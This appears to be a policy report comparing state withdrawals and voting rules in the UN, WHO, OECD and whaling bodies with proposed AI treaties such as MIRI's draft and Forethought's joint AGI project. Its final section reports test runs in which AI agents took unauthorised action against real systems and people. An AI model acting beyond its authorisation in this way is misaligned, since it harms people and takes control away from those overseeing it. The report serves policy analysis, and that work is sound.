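Governments also disagree about how members should vote once the treaty takes effect. The South Centre (2026), a research organisation of developing countries, wants the future conference of members to decide by simple majority, including on amendments and new protocols. On 4 December, Ireland asked on behalf of the European Union for broad consensus in that conference and for optional protocols. Ireland also wanted any duty to change existing commitments to apply only to states that had explicitly agreed to it, according to the running updates in Tax Justice Network's *UN tax convention* (2025). This dispute is closer to the problem of AI thresholds than the one in February 2025, because the conference's decisions might bind members that had voted against them.

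### An exemption from the minimum tax

While the UN talks went on without it, the United States won a concession on the OECD's minimum tax. Suppose an American group reports a $100 million profit in a tax haven that charges 5 per cent. The group would have to pay another $10 million to reach the 15 per cent minimum. The haven can collect this itself. Under the 2021 deal, the group's home state could collect it if the haven did not, and other countries where the group operated could divide it among themselves if neither did. The designers added that last step so that no home state could shelter its companies by refusing to take part.

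The United States objected that its companies already pay a separate American minimum tax on foreign profits. In the spring of 2025, Congress considered higher taxes on investors from countries whose taxes Washington regarded as unfair. In June, the other members of the G7 group of large rich democracies agreed to exempt American multinationals from the top-up taxes that foreign governments could charge on profits made outside their own countries. The Treasury then asked Congress to drop the proposed retaliation, and Congress did. The OECD's wider group of more than 140 members adopted the exemption in January 2026.

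That group works by consensus, so every member had a formal veto over the exemption, but none used it. A veto was little use to a country that feared American retaliation more than it valued the revenue. The United States had renounced the deal but kept its seat at the OECD, which was not on the list of 66 organisations to leave.

### Taxing companies whose home state stays out

A UN convention without the United States might change very little. Most of the largest technology companies are American, and ICIJ reports that officials in India questioned whether it was worth signing tax agreements that Washington did not support. Governments that taxed technology companies on their own have also backed down. India ended its levy on online advertising in April 2025, during trade talks with Washington. That June, Canada dropped its digital services tax after President Trump broke off trade negotiations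 over it.

However, a country can tax much of what a foreign company earns there without help from the company's home state. If a Kenyan business pays $1 million for American cloud services, Kenya can require it to withhold, say, 10 per cent and send the $100,000 to the tax office. The draft protocol on cross-border services covers such payments. The United States has income tax treaties with only four African countries, Egypt, Morocco, South Africa and Tunisia, so most of the continent has no such treaty that could restrict this tax. Ryding expects that the United States will "sooner or later" have to cooperate, because the convention will cover its multinationals whether it joins or not.

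Countries can already impose such taxes alone, so the convention would help only if it made them easier to defend. A hundred states with the same tax would be harder to punish than Canada was. The convention's reach may depend largely on Europe, because many American companies sell to the rest of the world through subsidiaries in Ireland and other EU states, which have tax treaties of their own. The convention could cover a good deal of American business if those states ratify, but it will cover much less if they stay out along with the United States.

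The minimum tax is the closest test of the idea, and its result was mixed. Governments designed a rule to reach companies whose home state refused to take part, but under American pressure they removed the provisions that did this. Each country kept the right to charge the minimum tax on profits that American companies make there.

States that agreed on AI limits without the United States would probably face the same boundary. They could set conditions for any model sold to their citizens, and a company that wanted access to their markets might comply. But they would have no comparable power over a training run in Texas, and the danger that a halt is meant to prevent could arise before the company sold anything abroad.

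## The United States withdrawals of 2025 and 2026: health, climate and 66 organisations

The walkout from the UN tax talks was one of dozens of American departures in 2025 and 2026. Together they allow a rough test of whether states leave because others can outvote them. The Trump administration mostly left organisations that can only advise the United States and stayed in those whose members can bind it, which suggests that the risk of being outvoted was not its main reason for leaving.

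### What the memorandum ordered

In February 2025, President Trump ordered a review of international organisations and of every treaty the United States had joined. His memorandum of 7 January 2026, reprinted in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), ordered withdrawal from 35 bodies outside the UN and 31 inside it. The memorandum left the review open, so more withdrawals may follow.

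For a UN body, the memorandum defines withdrawal as ceasing to take part in it or fund it, as far as American law allows. The definition had to be loose because a state cannot resign from many of these bodies. The Department of Economic and Social Affairs, for example, is part of the UN Secretariat. The UN budget pays for it, and the United States owes its share of that budget as long as it remains a UN member. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas point out that the UN University, also on the list, has no member states.

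The number 66 makes the withdrawal look larger than it is. The total includes four regional commissions of a single UN council, each counted separately, and a set of voluntary pledges on carbon-free electricity. The United States belongs to about 90 formal intergovernmental organisations, by von Borzyskowski and Vabulas's count, and only a handful of them are on the list.

The administration gave its reasons in general terms. In the fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations*, the White House complained of "radical climate policies, global governance, and ideological programs", wasted money and bodies that often criticise American policies. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, called the organisations redundant, mismanaged or contrary to American interests, according to a summary by the American Society of International Law (ASIL). The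 fact sheet mentions sovereignty several times but does not mention voting rules.

### How many of the 66 could bind the United States

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, one of the best-known organisations on the list, reviews published research. Governments approve its summaries line by line and by consensus, so an American delegation could delay any sentence it objected to. No government has to act on the summaries.

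The UN climate convention of 1992 is a treaty, but it gave the United States nearly as much protection. Its members work by consensus, and an amendment binds only the states that accept it. A new annex binds every member that does not reject it within six months, but annexes may contain only lists, forms and similar descriptive material.

In a few of the other bodies, members could outvote the United States on small matters. The International Tropical Timber Organization gives 1,000 votes to countries that produce timber and 1,000 to those that consume it, and if consensus fails, a decision needs a majority in each group. The United States could lose such a vote on the organisation's budget, which members fund through dues. In the Commission for Environmental Cooperation, Canada and Mexico can together order a factual report on whether the United States enforces its own environmental laws,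 but the report is not binding.

The International Residual Mechanism for Criminal Tribunals is the only body on the list that can give states orders. It finishes the work of the courts for Rwanda and the former Yugoslavia, and states must obey its requests for arrests and evidence. Its judges issue these orders without a vote of member states. The United States voted to create it in the Security Council, where it could have used its veto. Leaving doesn't end the duty to cooperate, which comes from the UN Charter.

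Going by their founding documents, none of the 66 organisations could impose a new rule on American companies by outvoting the United States. Several of the organisations it stayed in have more power, as the table shows.

| Body | Can other members bind the United States by vote? | American decision |
|---|---|---|
| Climate science panel | No | Leave |
| Climate convention | No | Leave |
| Tropical timber organisation | Only on its budget | Leave |
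| World Health Organization | On dues, and on health regulations it does not reject in time | Leave (ordered in 2025) |
| UN Security Council | No, because it has a veto | Stay |
| Ozone treaty | Yes, on limits for listed chemicals | Stay |
| International Maritime Organization | Yes, on many shipping rules, unless it objects | Stay |

In October 2025 the International Maritime Organization was due to vote on a charge on ships' carbon emissions, which needed a two-thirds majority to pass. The United States, which had remained a member, threatened the charge's supporters with tariffs, visa restrictions and port fees, and the members voted 57 to 49 to postpone the decision for a year. A powerful state that expects to lose a vote can also stay in an organisation and threaten other members instead of leaving.

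One weakness of this comparison is that the United States seldom joins a body that can bind it on something important unless it first gets a veto, as in the Security Council, or expects to gain from the rules, as it did with ozone. It therefore belonged to few organisations that it could have left for fear of a binding vote. The list is good evidence that the United States leaves bodies that can't bind it, but weak evidence of what it would do after a serious defeat.

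### Leaving the World Health Organization

The World Health Organization (WHO) had the most legal power of the bodies the administration left. Each of its 194 members has one vote in its Assembly, which sets the dues all members must pay. The Assembly can also adopt treaties, which bind only the states that ratify them, and regulations, which bind every member that does not object by a deadline.

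President Trump ordered the withdrawal from WHO on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025, and the government formally notified the UN two days later. A year later, in the CDC's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026), the government blamed WHO's handling of COVID-19, its failure to reform, and its lack of independence from the "inappropriate political influence" of its members. The last complaint comes closest to being about votes, but it seems to be aimed at China, which has one vote in the Assembly, as Malawi does.

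Money was also an issue, but the administration could have saved most of it without leaving the WHO. American dues averaged about $111 million a year and voluntary payments about $570 million, according to HHS, the US health department. The government could have stopped the voluntary payments, some 84 per cent of the total, at any time. By leaving, it also lost access to other countries' data that could give early warning of an outbreak, and officials admitted that they had not yet replaced this access, according to the Associated Press' *US completes withdrawal from World Health Organization* (2026).

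Whether the United States has legally left the World Health Organization (WHO) is disputed. WHO's constitution has no exit clause because its founders wanted every country to be a member. So in 1948 Congress approved joining on the condition that the United States could leave on a year's notice, provided it met its financial obligations for the current fiscal year. The World Health Assembly accepted this condition, which gave the United States a right to withdraw that no other member has. Just Security's *Has the U.S. Actually Withdrawn from the World Health Organization?* argues that the United States is still a member because payment is a condition of leaving and it has stopped paying.

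HHS nevertheless declared the exit complete on 22 January 2026. The State Department refused to pay the arrears, which CIDRAP's *US formally withdraws from World Health Organization, leaving debt* puts at $278 million for 2024 and 2025. Just Security puts them at $133 million or more, perhaps because WHO bills its larger members half in dollars and half in Swiss francs. SaharaReporters (2026) reported that Lawrence Gostin, a health law specialist at Georgetown University, called the withdrawal "a clear violation of U.S. law" but added that Trump would probably get away with it.

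In May 2026, WHO's other members used about the only penalty they had. They agreed without debate to suspend the American vote from May 2027 if the dues remain unpaid, according to Health Policy Watch's *World Health Assembly to Suspend USA's Voting Rights, Retains Iran's*. The suspension would have little effect on a government that has stopped attending. The withdrawal had a far greater effect on WHO, which cut its planned budget by 21 per cent and laid off nearly a quarter of its staff.

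Argentina announced its own departure in 2025, though it had no condition like the American one to rely on. The Assembly took note of the letter and decided that no further action was desirable, according to WHO's *Member States establish joint process to support reforms of global health architecture*. When seven Soviet-bloc states left in 1949 and 1950, WHO listed them as "inactive members" until they returned some years later and paid a fraction of what they owed. The lack of an exit clause in a treaty may make it easier for states to return, but it doesn't seem to stop them from leaving.

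### The right to reject a health regulation

WHO's International Health Regulations set rules for how governments detect, report and respond to outbreaks that may cross borders. The United States, under President Biden, started the process that led to the latest amendments with a proposal in January 2022. Other governments added hundreds of their own, and on 1 June 2024 the World Health Assembly adopted a much reduced set by consensus. The amendments define a new, higher alert level, the "pandemic emergency", require each state to name an authority responsible for the regulations, and promote fairer access to medicines and vaccines.

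WHO notified governments of the amendments on 19 September 2024, which gave them ten months to reject the changes or enter reservations. The United States rejected them on 18 July 2025, one day before the deadline. HHS claimed in *The United States Rejects Amendments to International Health Regulations* (2025) that the amendments would let WHO order lockdowns and travel restrictions worldwide. This was false, because the regulations define WHO's recommendations as non-binding advice and the amendments didn't change that. In the inequality from the opening section, the government was reacting to a mostly imaginary loss (L), and drafting a narrower power can't remove such a loss.

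The United States freed itself from the amendments simply by sending a letter rejecting them. Otherwise they would have bound it even outside WHO, as HHS acknowledged, because a state can be a party to the regulations without being a WHO member. The United States remains bound by the 2005 version, including the duty to report a serious outbreak within 24 hours.

The American letter did not block the amendments for anyone else either. They took effect for most parties on 19 September 2025. Eleven governments rejected them, seven of them only because their parliaments had to approve first. More than 180 accepted, mostly by doing nothing, which under an ordinary treaty would have left them unbound.

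But the right to reject regulations did not keep the United States in the organisation. The government had announced its exit six months before it used that right. It could refuse any treaty by not ratifying it and any regulation by sending a letter, so a vote could cost it only dues. In the inequality, p·L was therefore close to zero, and the administration must have thought that membership (B) was worth less than staying outside (X).

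An AI threshold with the same opt-out would probably spread quickly among non-frontier states. But the United States and China, whose companies the threshold would have to stop, could each opt out by letter.

### A pandemic treaty without the Americans

The Assembly also adopted a Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, without the United States taking part. The South Centre (2025) explains that, unlike the regulations, the agreement binds only the states that ratify it. The United States could therefore have joined the negotiations without being bound by the result. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas suggest that its absence may have helped the other states finish a text they could not otherwise have agreed on.

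That may be true of the main text, but the hardest part is unsettled. Poorer countries want a guaranteed share of vaccines and drugs in return for samples of new pathogens, and states cannot sign the agreement until they finish an annex on this exchange, which they had not done by October 2026. Although the United States had left WHO, it could still obstruct elsewhere, and by then it had blocked a UN declaration on preparing for pandemics, according to *United States blocks UN pandemic preparedness declaration* (2026) from the World Socialist Web Site, a partisan outlet.

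### What usually drives states out

The American withdrawals all come from one government, so they are a narrow basis for a general rule. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas looked more widely, searching news archives and organisations' records for every exit since 1914. They found 488, about a fifth of them suspensions, in data covering 534 organisations and 198 countries. The data include only treaty-based organisations with at least three member states, a secretariat and regular meetings, so most of the 66 would be excluded.

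The United States in 2025 fits the pattern from the opening section, in which states leave because their preferences have drifted and their relative power has declined, whether or not the organisation has much authority. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas also found no consistent effect of nationalism or populism, since many nationalist governments stay in the organisations they denounce. The political scientist Seung-Whan Choi disputed this in 2022 and found that nationalism is an important cause of withdrawal. The disagreement is hard to settle with so few cases.

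Most states that leave an organisation do so alone, but a powerful state can lead others to leave. Britain quit the UN's industrial development agency in 2012, and eight countries followed over the next five years. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024) found that withdrawals in general do not end an organisation, although losing founding members can hasten its end. The exit of an economically powerful state even seemed to help organisations survive, often because they reformed or the state came back. An AI threshold regime could not count on the same outcome. WHO can still fight measles without American help, but a halt on frontier training would lose most of its purpose without the United States.

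Averages also hide cases in which a lost vote plainly did matter, the clearest of which is whaling. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted by the required three-quarters majority to suspend commercial whaling. Under its treaty, a member that objects to a decision within a set time is not bound by it. Norway objected, and it remains a member and still hunts whales. Iceland did not object, left in 1992 and returned ten years later with a reservation that exempted it from the ban. Japan objected at first but withdrew its objection under American pressure, then spent three decades trying to change the rule as a member. It announced in 2018 that it was leaving, and resumed commercial whaling the next year.

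All three states wanted to hunt whales, and their membership tracked fairly closely whether they could opt out of the ban. An opt-out can therefore keep a state that objects to a single rule. It did not keep the United States in WHO, because the United States objected to the organisation itself. Keeping Norway also weakened the whaling ban, which does not cover the whales that Norwegians kill.

### A year's notice

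Most organisations make a state wait between six months and a year after it announces its exit before it can leave. The United States gave notice of its withdrawal from the climate convention on 27 February 2026, and the withdrawal takes effect a year later, according to the United Nations' *C.N.102.2026.TREATIES-XXVII.7 (Depositary Notification)* (2026).

A delay before withdrawal takes effect can preserve a state's membership if its government changes in time. Trump first gave notice to WHO in July 2020, and Biden cancelled it the following January. The Paris climate agreement of 2015 had a longer delay because no party could give notice during its first three years. Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave, but the exit took effect only on 4 November 2020, and the country rejoined on 19 February 2021, according to 21st Century Chronicle. By the second withdrawal,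 those three years had passed, so the exit took twelve months.

A state keeps its legal duties during a notice period, but nobody can make it act like a member. After announcing its exit from WHO, the United States stopped paying and recalled its staff well before the one-year notice period ended. A government that had given notice to an AI regime might likewise stop observing a limit on training. The notice period would be of little use unless the other members could immediately withhold something from that government, such as chips.

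American law makes leaving a treaty much easier than joining one. Presidents have long withdrawn from treaties without asking the Senate, and the Supreme Court declined in 1979 to rule on whether they may. Lawyers disagree about whether the Senate's 1992 consent to the climate convention still stands. If it does, a later president could rejoin without a new vote. The Center for Biological Diversity, which opposes the withdrawal, thinks a president could reverse it, but calls a new two-thirds majority in the Senate nearly impossible.

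About half of the states that withdraw from an organisation eventually return, according to von Borzyskowski and Vabulas. The United States has left UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, three times. It returned in 2003, partly to win support for the war in Iraq, and in 2023, partly because it did not want China to shape global standards, including those on AI, in its absence. Its third exit takes effect on 31 December 2026. Even a temporary absence could undermine an AI threshold, because a company might need only a year to build the system that the threshold was meant to prevent.

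### Votes, money, ideology and elections

Voting rules explain little of this record. WHO gave each member one vote throughout the period in which the United States gave notice of withdrawal in 2020, cancelled it in 2021 and gave notice again in 2025, so the voting rule can't account for those changes. The United States also decided to leave both the climate convention, where consensus protected it, and bodies in which it had no veto.

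Cost is a better explanation for leaving the minor bodies. The January list includes the International Cotton Advisory Committee, a study group on lead and zinc, and a forum of European highway laboratories, none of which obviously threatens American sovereignty. Canada likewise left three organisations in the early 2010s, including the timber organisation, after passing an austerity budget. But small savings would not justify leaving WHO or the climate convention, especially as the administration could have stayed and paid less.

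Ideology fits the overall pattern of withdrawals. At least sixteen of the 66 organisations deal with climate, clean energy or the natural environment, and others work on gender, migration or development. But the administration stayed in the ozone treaty, whose limits on climate-warming gases American manufacturers support. No industry of comparable influence supported the climate science panel.

Domestic politics therefore seems the best explanation for the timing, and ideology for most of the choices. Elections changed what the American government wanted, and it then left the bodies it disagreed with unless they were useful to it or to companies it listened to. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas similarly point to influence, noting that the administration stayed in the UN, where it has a veto, and the World Bank, where it has the most votes. A veto probably helps to keep a state in an organisation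 that also does something the state wants.

The record offers little evidence that an AI regime could keep the United States in by giving up the power to bind its members. The same government voted against the UN's AI panel, which can only write reports. But the record doesn't show that binding votes are safe either, because none of the bodies the United States left could have ordered an American company to stop its most valuable work. Japan's departure from the International Whaling Commission over whaling, a small industry, is a better guide to how a state might respond to such an order.

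## AI proposals that keep the veto with the United States and China

Several researchers have designed agreements under which AI companies could receive the kind of order that drove Japan out of the whaling commission. Some of these researchers would let the United States or China refuse the order, hoping to keep that country in the agreement. Their proposals range from a halt on AI progress to a joint project to build more powerful systems.

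### A halt that two states would run

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) drafted a treaty against superintelligence, which they define as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. MIRI, a Californian group, expects superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction. The drafters would prefer to limit what AI systems can do, but nobody can reliably predict a system's abilities before training it, so the treaty limits the computation used in training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps chips perform.

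| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No report or approval |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Advance report, and written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors |
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited, with rare exceptions |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ | Prohibited, with rare exceptions |

Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, could reach the lower threshold in a week and the upper one in two years. Members would have to put any larger cluster in a monitored facility. The upper threshold is strict, since GPT-4, released in 2023, took more than ten times as much computation. Companies could keep running their existing models.

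A Coalition Technical Body would track chips, monitor training and propose new thresholds. Above it, an Executive Council would set policy, approve inspections and appoint the technical body's Director-General. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes the United States and China as the Council's members "initially and perhaps ultimately". Both would have to agree on every positive decision, and either could veto the technical body's decisions. They would also pay the whole regular budget, so other members could not gain influence by withholding money.

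A closely related draft has no veto. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is an online companion to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It has the same upper threshold, but its Council consists of the Security Council's five permanent members and ten elected states. If they cannot reach consensus on a new threshold within 24 hours, a majority of those voting decides, so eight of the fifteen could overrule both the United States and China. Scher and colleagues defend their smaller Council as faster, because fewer governments would have to agree to a change, and also cite "underlying geopolitical realities".

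### Brazil asks for a lower threshold

Suppose Brazil has joined the treaty, and its scientists find that a new training method makes even a run of 10²³ operations dangerous. Brazil wants the upper threshold cut from 10²⁴ to 10²³.

It sends its evidence to the technical body, whose Director-General can lower a threshold immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The cut lasts thirty days, apparently even if a Council member objects, although each member's general veto over the technical body leaves some doubt. To last longer, the cut needs approval from both the United States and China. If China approves and the United States refuses, the threshold returns to 10²⁴.

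China could still get most of what it wanted. Any run between 10²² and 10²⁴ needs written approval from both countries' inspectors, so within this range either country can in practice tighten the limit without the other's consent. For example, China could refuse every American run above 10²³, and the United States could do the same to China. Brazil has no inspectors with this power, but it has the following rights.

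| What Brazil can do | What happens next |
|---|---|
| Send evidence to the technical body | The Director-General may cut the threshold for thirty days |
| Speak at a Council session | Only if the Council invites it |
| Send a representative to the division that classifies dangerous research | Either Council member can veto the division's changes |
| Ask for an inspection of a suspicious site | Both Council members must agree |
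| Recommend an amendment | The Council must consider it but may refuse |
| Attend a review conference every three years | Any amendment still needs both Council members |

Nearly all of this is voice. The main exception is that any member with credible evidence of a forbidden project may act against it, even by sabotage or air strikes, without asking the Council first, though the Council reviews the action afterwards. This right covers only violations, so members could not use it against an American training run within the restored threshold, which would be legal.

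The Council can also bind Brazil to new duties, because its two members can amend the treaty by agreeing with each other. Unlike the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the draft does not require any other state to ratify the change. If Brazil objected, it could withdraw on twelve months' notice, but during that year it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and any chip-making equipment. Other states could still attack its data centres afterwards if they found evidence of work on superintelligence, so withdrawal is a very poor alternative for Brazil. The same terms formally apply to the United States and China, but making either of them hand over its chips would be far harder.

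Brazil would probably have little chance to change these terms. MIRI describes a path to adoption in which the United States and China first exchange information, then test ways to verify limits and negotiate the main commitments. Most other countries join later.

### Rules that chips enforce

Scher and colleagues rely mostly on inspectors, but the chips could apply some rules. In *Part III* of a series commissioned by the British research agency ARIA, Aarne and Petrie (2025) discuss a proposed security processor that would sit beside an AI chip in a tamper-resistant case. It would check each computation against agreed rules and block forbidden ones. Governments would change the rules by cryptographically signing a software update.

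A few named states or blocs could serve as approvers, all of which must sign every update. Alternatively, members could share *n* votes and adopt an update with any *k* of them, an arrangement called "k of n". Aarne and Petrie expect major states to reject any version that doesn't give them enough votes to block an update. Otherwise a coalition could slow down a type of chip that mainly one country uses, or force the leading country to share its technology.

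They give this blocking share as *n* − *k* votes, but it is one vote more, *n* − *k* + 1. If an update needs 70 of 100 votes, the other 70 can still pass it when 30 are opposed, so blocking it takes 31. One vote matters little among 100, but it matters a great deal among three blocs with one vote each. If any two blocs can pass an update, the formula *n* − *k* would wrongly give a single bloc a veto.

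The correct formula also shows what share is left for everyone else if the United States and China each get the smallest share that can block an update.

| Votes needed, out of 100 | Blocking share | Both builders together | All other states | Could the other states block together? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 41 | 82 | 18 | No |
| 67 | 34 | 68 | 32 | No |
| 70 | 31 | 62 | 38 | Yes |
| 80 | 21 | 42 | 58 | Yes |

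At 67 votes, the two builders can pass an update alone, and the other states can neither pass nor stop anything. At 70, the builders need eight more votes, and the other states can also veto an update if they unite. If non-frontier states cannot prevent the builders from getting vetoes, they should bargain for a high majority requirement. This would give them more influence over new rules but make any update harder to agree on.

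Named approvers could also give other states a real share of power. Aarne and Petrie suggest that smaller states might act as one collective approver. If the United States, China and this bloc all had to sign, the bloc would have the same veto as the other two. Its members would still need a way to decide when to sign, and the Group of 77's split over the Russian draft at the UN suggests this would be difficult.

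Each update in this system would expire, perhaps after three months, and a chip without a valid update would shut down or fall back on more restrictive rules. Vetoing a new update would then stop advanced AI work instead of preserving the old threshold. Aarne and Petrie worry that an approver could use this to extract concessions, especially if it had secretly found a way around the controls on its own chips. They would therefore let some fraction of the approvers extend the old rules.

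If extensions need signatures from two of the three approvers, the United States and China could extend the old rules without the bloc's consent. The bloc could block an extension if either country also refused to sign. Aarne and Petrie mention this as a possible advantage, because some states could then insist on more safety or a fairer distribution of benefits. They also consider letting each major approver stop AI research by refusing to sign, while chips used for ordinary services keep running under the restrictive rules.

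They see a drawback in giving many states a veto over new rules. The rules can be only as strict as the most risk-tolerant state will accept, and a larger group is more likely to include a very tolerant one. The technology is also unproven. Its designers would have to make the chips hard to tamper with and write rules that a processor can check without information about how people will use the results.

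### A joint project with an American majority

Forethought proposes that governments build artificial general intelligence (AGI) together, in a project modelled on Intelsat. AGI here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. Members would need the project's permission and oversight to train a system with more than 10²⁷ operations. This limit is a thousand times Scher and colleagues' upper threshold.

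The nine founders are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Votes depend on equity, but Forethought assigns the founders' equity directly instead of basing it on computing power or use.

| Holder | Share of equity |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The other eight founders together | 15% |
| Reserved for all countries in good standing | 10% |
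| On sale to other countries and to companies | 23% |

Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major ones, such as releasing a model, need two thirds of the votes and the support of two thirds of the founders. The United States could block these alone, as could any four founders together. The founders hold 67 per cent of the votes between them, just enough to pass a major decision without anyone else's support if they all agreed. The draft treaty text at the end of the proposal leaves out the founders' separate vote, and this omission would remove much of the smaller founders' protection.

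The project may change the 10²⁷ limit as it learns more about AI, and such changes are not on the list of major decisions. The United States could therefore raise or lower the limit with its own votes alone, unless the change counted as a treaty amendment.

American control might be even greater, because companies can buy equity but cannot vote. If companies bought all of the 23 per cent and the reserved 10 per cent also carried no votes, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 67 votes, or 78 per cent. It could then reach a two-thirds majority alone, and the founders' separate vote would be the only check on it.

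China would have no veto. It could join later and buy equity, but even if it bought the whole 23 per cent, it would fall well short of the third needed to block a major decision. Forethought left China out of the founders because it assumed the United States would refuse to include it. The United States would therefore be protected from being outvoted, while China would be expected to accept American terms.

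States that stay out can remain in good standing if they do not train systems above the limit without permission and do not attack members. They would receive cheap but restricted access to the project's models, the right to trade in AI products, and a promise that members will not use AI to violate their sovereignty. They would also share the reserved 10 per cent of the equity, with half divided equally among countries and half by population. If every UN member qualified, Malawi would get about 0.04 per cent, or roughly $39 million from every $100 billion of profit. Outside states that do not meet the conditions would lose all AI-related trade with members.

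The plan has safeguards that do not depend on votes. Half of the project's computing power would be outside the United States, and every founder would have a switch that could shut down the data centres. If the technology allowed it, each founder would also hold part of an encrypted copy of the finished model, which could be unlocked only if two thirds of the founders agreed. These measures are meant to stop the United States from seizing the project once it has built AGI. Forethought concedes that the United States might not accept the switches, and mentions an alternative in which each founder could destroy only its own chips.

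These terms are all interim, and permanent ones would follow within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. The United States gave up its veto in Intelsat's permanent agreement when it expected its share of use to fall anyway. A state that had just gained control of AGI would probably expect its advantage to grow, so it would have less reason to give up its majority.

### Why designers give the builders the last word

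The three proposals share the argument that a threshold has no effect unless it covers the countries where companies might cross it, and that those countries will not join if others can decide for them. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months, so they consider both countries essential to any agreement. Forethought admits that its plan underrepresents most of humanity, but calls it perhaps the best feasible option if the United States is essential and will not accept less influence.

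The claim that the United States and China are indispensable is hard to dispute, but it supports giving them a veto only if they would refuse to join without one. Both joined the ozone treaty without a veto, though they had much less to lose from limits on refrigerants than from limits on AI.

Scher and colleagues also designed their proposal for a future in which both governments fear superintelligence. A government with this fear would want a low threshold itself, so it would not expect to lose much if others lowered one. The veto would therefore matter least in the future it was designed for. Aarne and Petrie's worry that votes could be aimed at one country's chips is a better reason for a veto, because two governments could agree about the danger of AI and still distrust each other's motives.

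A veto would not be enough if a builder expected to gain by leaving. Aarne and Petrie model two rival powers, neither of which can outvote the other, and set the value of a working agreement at 1 and that of losing the race, or of a catastrophe, at 0. A power stays in the agreement as long as

W × (1 − d) × q < 1

where W is the value of winning the race, d is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe, and q is the chance that the first to cheat wins it if no catastrophe occurs. If W is 1.5 and d is 10 per cent, a power stays unless its chance of winning exceeds 74 per cent. But if it thinks winning is worth three times as much as the agreement, it leaves even when that chance is only one half.

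### Frozen limits and interested judges

Under Scher and colleagues' draft, deadlock would do the most harm at the lower threshold. The inspectors' approval lets each builder restrain runs above 10²² operations, but smaller runs need no approval. The draft cites an estimate that better methods have cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by about two thirds each year. If that continued, a run of 10²² operations could match today's run of 10²⁴ in a little over four years. The lower threshold would then have to fall, but after the thirty-day emergency period, either Washington or Beijing could block the change by objecting.

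The proposal partly addresses this problem in two ways. Its treaty would also ban most research into more efficient training, which should make progress much slower. The proposal also treats the difficulty of change as an advantage, because it protects strict limits from short-term pressure to relax them. But leaving a limit on computation unchanged gradually relaxes it as training methods improve.

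Requiring both builders to agree would not stop them from loosening the limits together. If both decided that 10²⁵ operations was safe, they could raise the upper threshold tenfold, and the other members could do little more than object. Rivalry makes this less likely, but two governments whose companies were losing money under the same limit might well agree to it.

The Council also judges violations. Because its positive decisions need consensus, the United States could veto an inspection of an American data centre or a finding that it had broken the treaty, and China could do the same. Bernard Baruch tried to abolish this protection for violators in 1946. Scher and colleagues rely instead on each country's intelligence agencies, to which the technical body must pass everything it learns. Either country could then act against a forbidden project without the Council's approval. Baruch's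 critics made a similar point about the Security Council. The option to act without approval is more useful to China than to Brazil, which has no comparable intelligence service and little power to punish the United States.

On the forum LessWrong, a reader of Forethought's plan objected that the United States could decide most questions against everyone else and a few countries could decide the rest. The reader doubted that China, Europe or the countries of South America and the Middle East would agree to this. Forethought argues in the plan itself that outsiders would have even less control if the United States built AGI alone. That is a reason to join, but it rests on the alternative being worse and gives most states no more influence over the limit.

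### Chip controls that others would have to enforce

The proposals from Scher and colleagues and from Forethought both need help from states that make chips or the machines that produce them. Nvidia designs most AI chips, but the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors. TSMC uses machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces, and two or three companies supply most of the fast memory. Scher and colleagues estimate that a halt by the United States and China alone would last only a couple of years before someone else caught up, so these suppliers may also be indispensable.

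Their draft nevertheless gives the two Council members a great deal of control over the suppliers' business. ASML would need approval from both Washington and Beijing to sell a machine for making AI chips, even to another member. The Council could also limit how many AI chips the world produced each year. The Dutch government would have to enforce these decisions without a vote on them.

Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could follow the rules and accept inspections without becoming a party to the agreement, as it does under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but it would then have no formal voice in the agreement.

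The authors expect most states to cooperate anyway. Only members could own large clusters of AI chips, which gives states a strong reason to join, and the United States and China could offer security or threaten sanctions. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares the agreement to a defensive alliance between former rivals facing an urgent common threat. MIRI argues that a coalition can succeed even if some states refuse to join, provided it controls advanced chips, the factories that make them and cloud access to them. But it has that control only if the supplier states are members and enforce its rules.

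Forethought's proposal gives some of these suppliers more authority. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany would be founders because of their place in the supply chain, and they could threaten to withhold equipment if the United States tried to build AGI alone. The Council proposed by Scher and colleagues could also be expanded to include states with particular leverage over AI.

But each new Council member would get a veto. If each member independently had a 90 per cent chance of approving a cut in a threshold, the chance that all of them would approve it would be 81 per cent with two members and 59 per cent with five.

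## The case for giving other states binding votes on AI thresholds

Most people who want other states to have more authority over AI argue that a company in one country could cause a catastrophe that killed people in all the others. Unlike an additional veto, an additional vote doesn't necessarily make a council less likely to lower a threshold, because a majority can act despite a few objections.

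### The argument from exposure

Supporters of binding votes argue that harm from a frontier model can cross borders and reach people who did not choose the risk. If the only governments that set a limit are those that profit when companies exceed it, they say, the limit has no authority over everyone else.

Tests provide some evidence that harm could spread abroad. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, note that the UK's AI Security Institute recorded nineteen events, across ten test runs, in which AI agents took unauthorised action against real systems and people. None of these was a catastrophe, but an agent that can reach real systems can probably reach them in other countries too. Schwab and colleagues also write that governments outside the United States and China have to deal with models from companies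 they can neither license nor tax.

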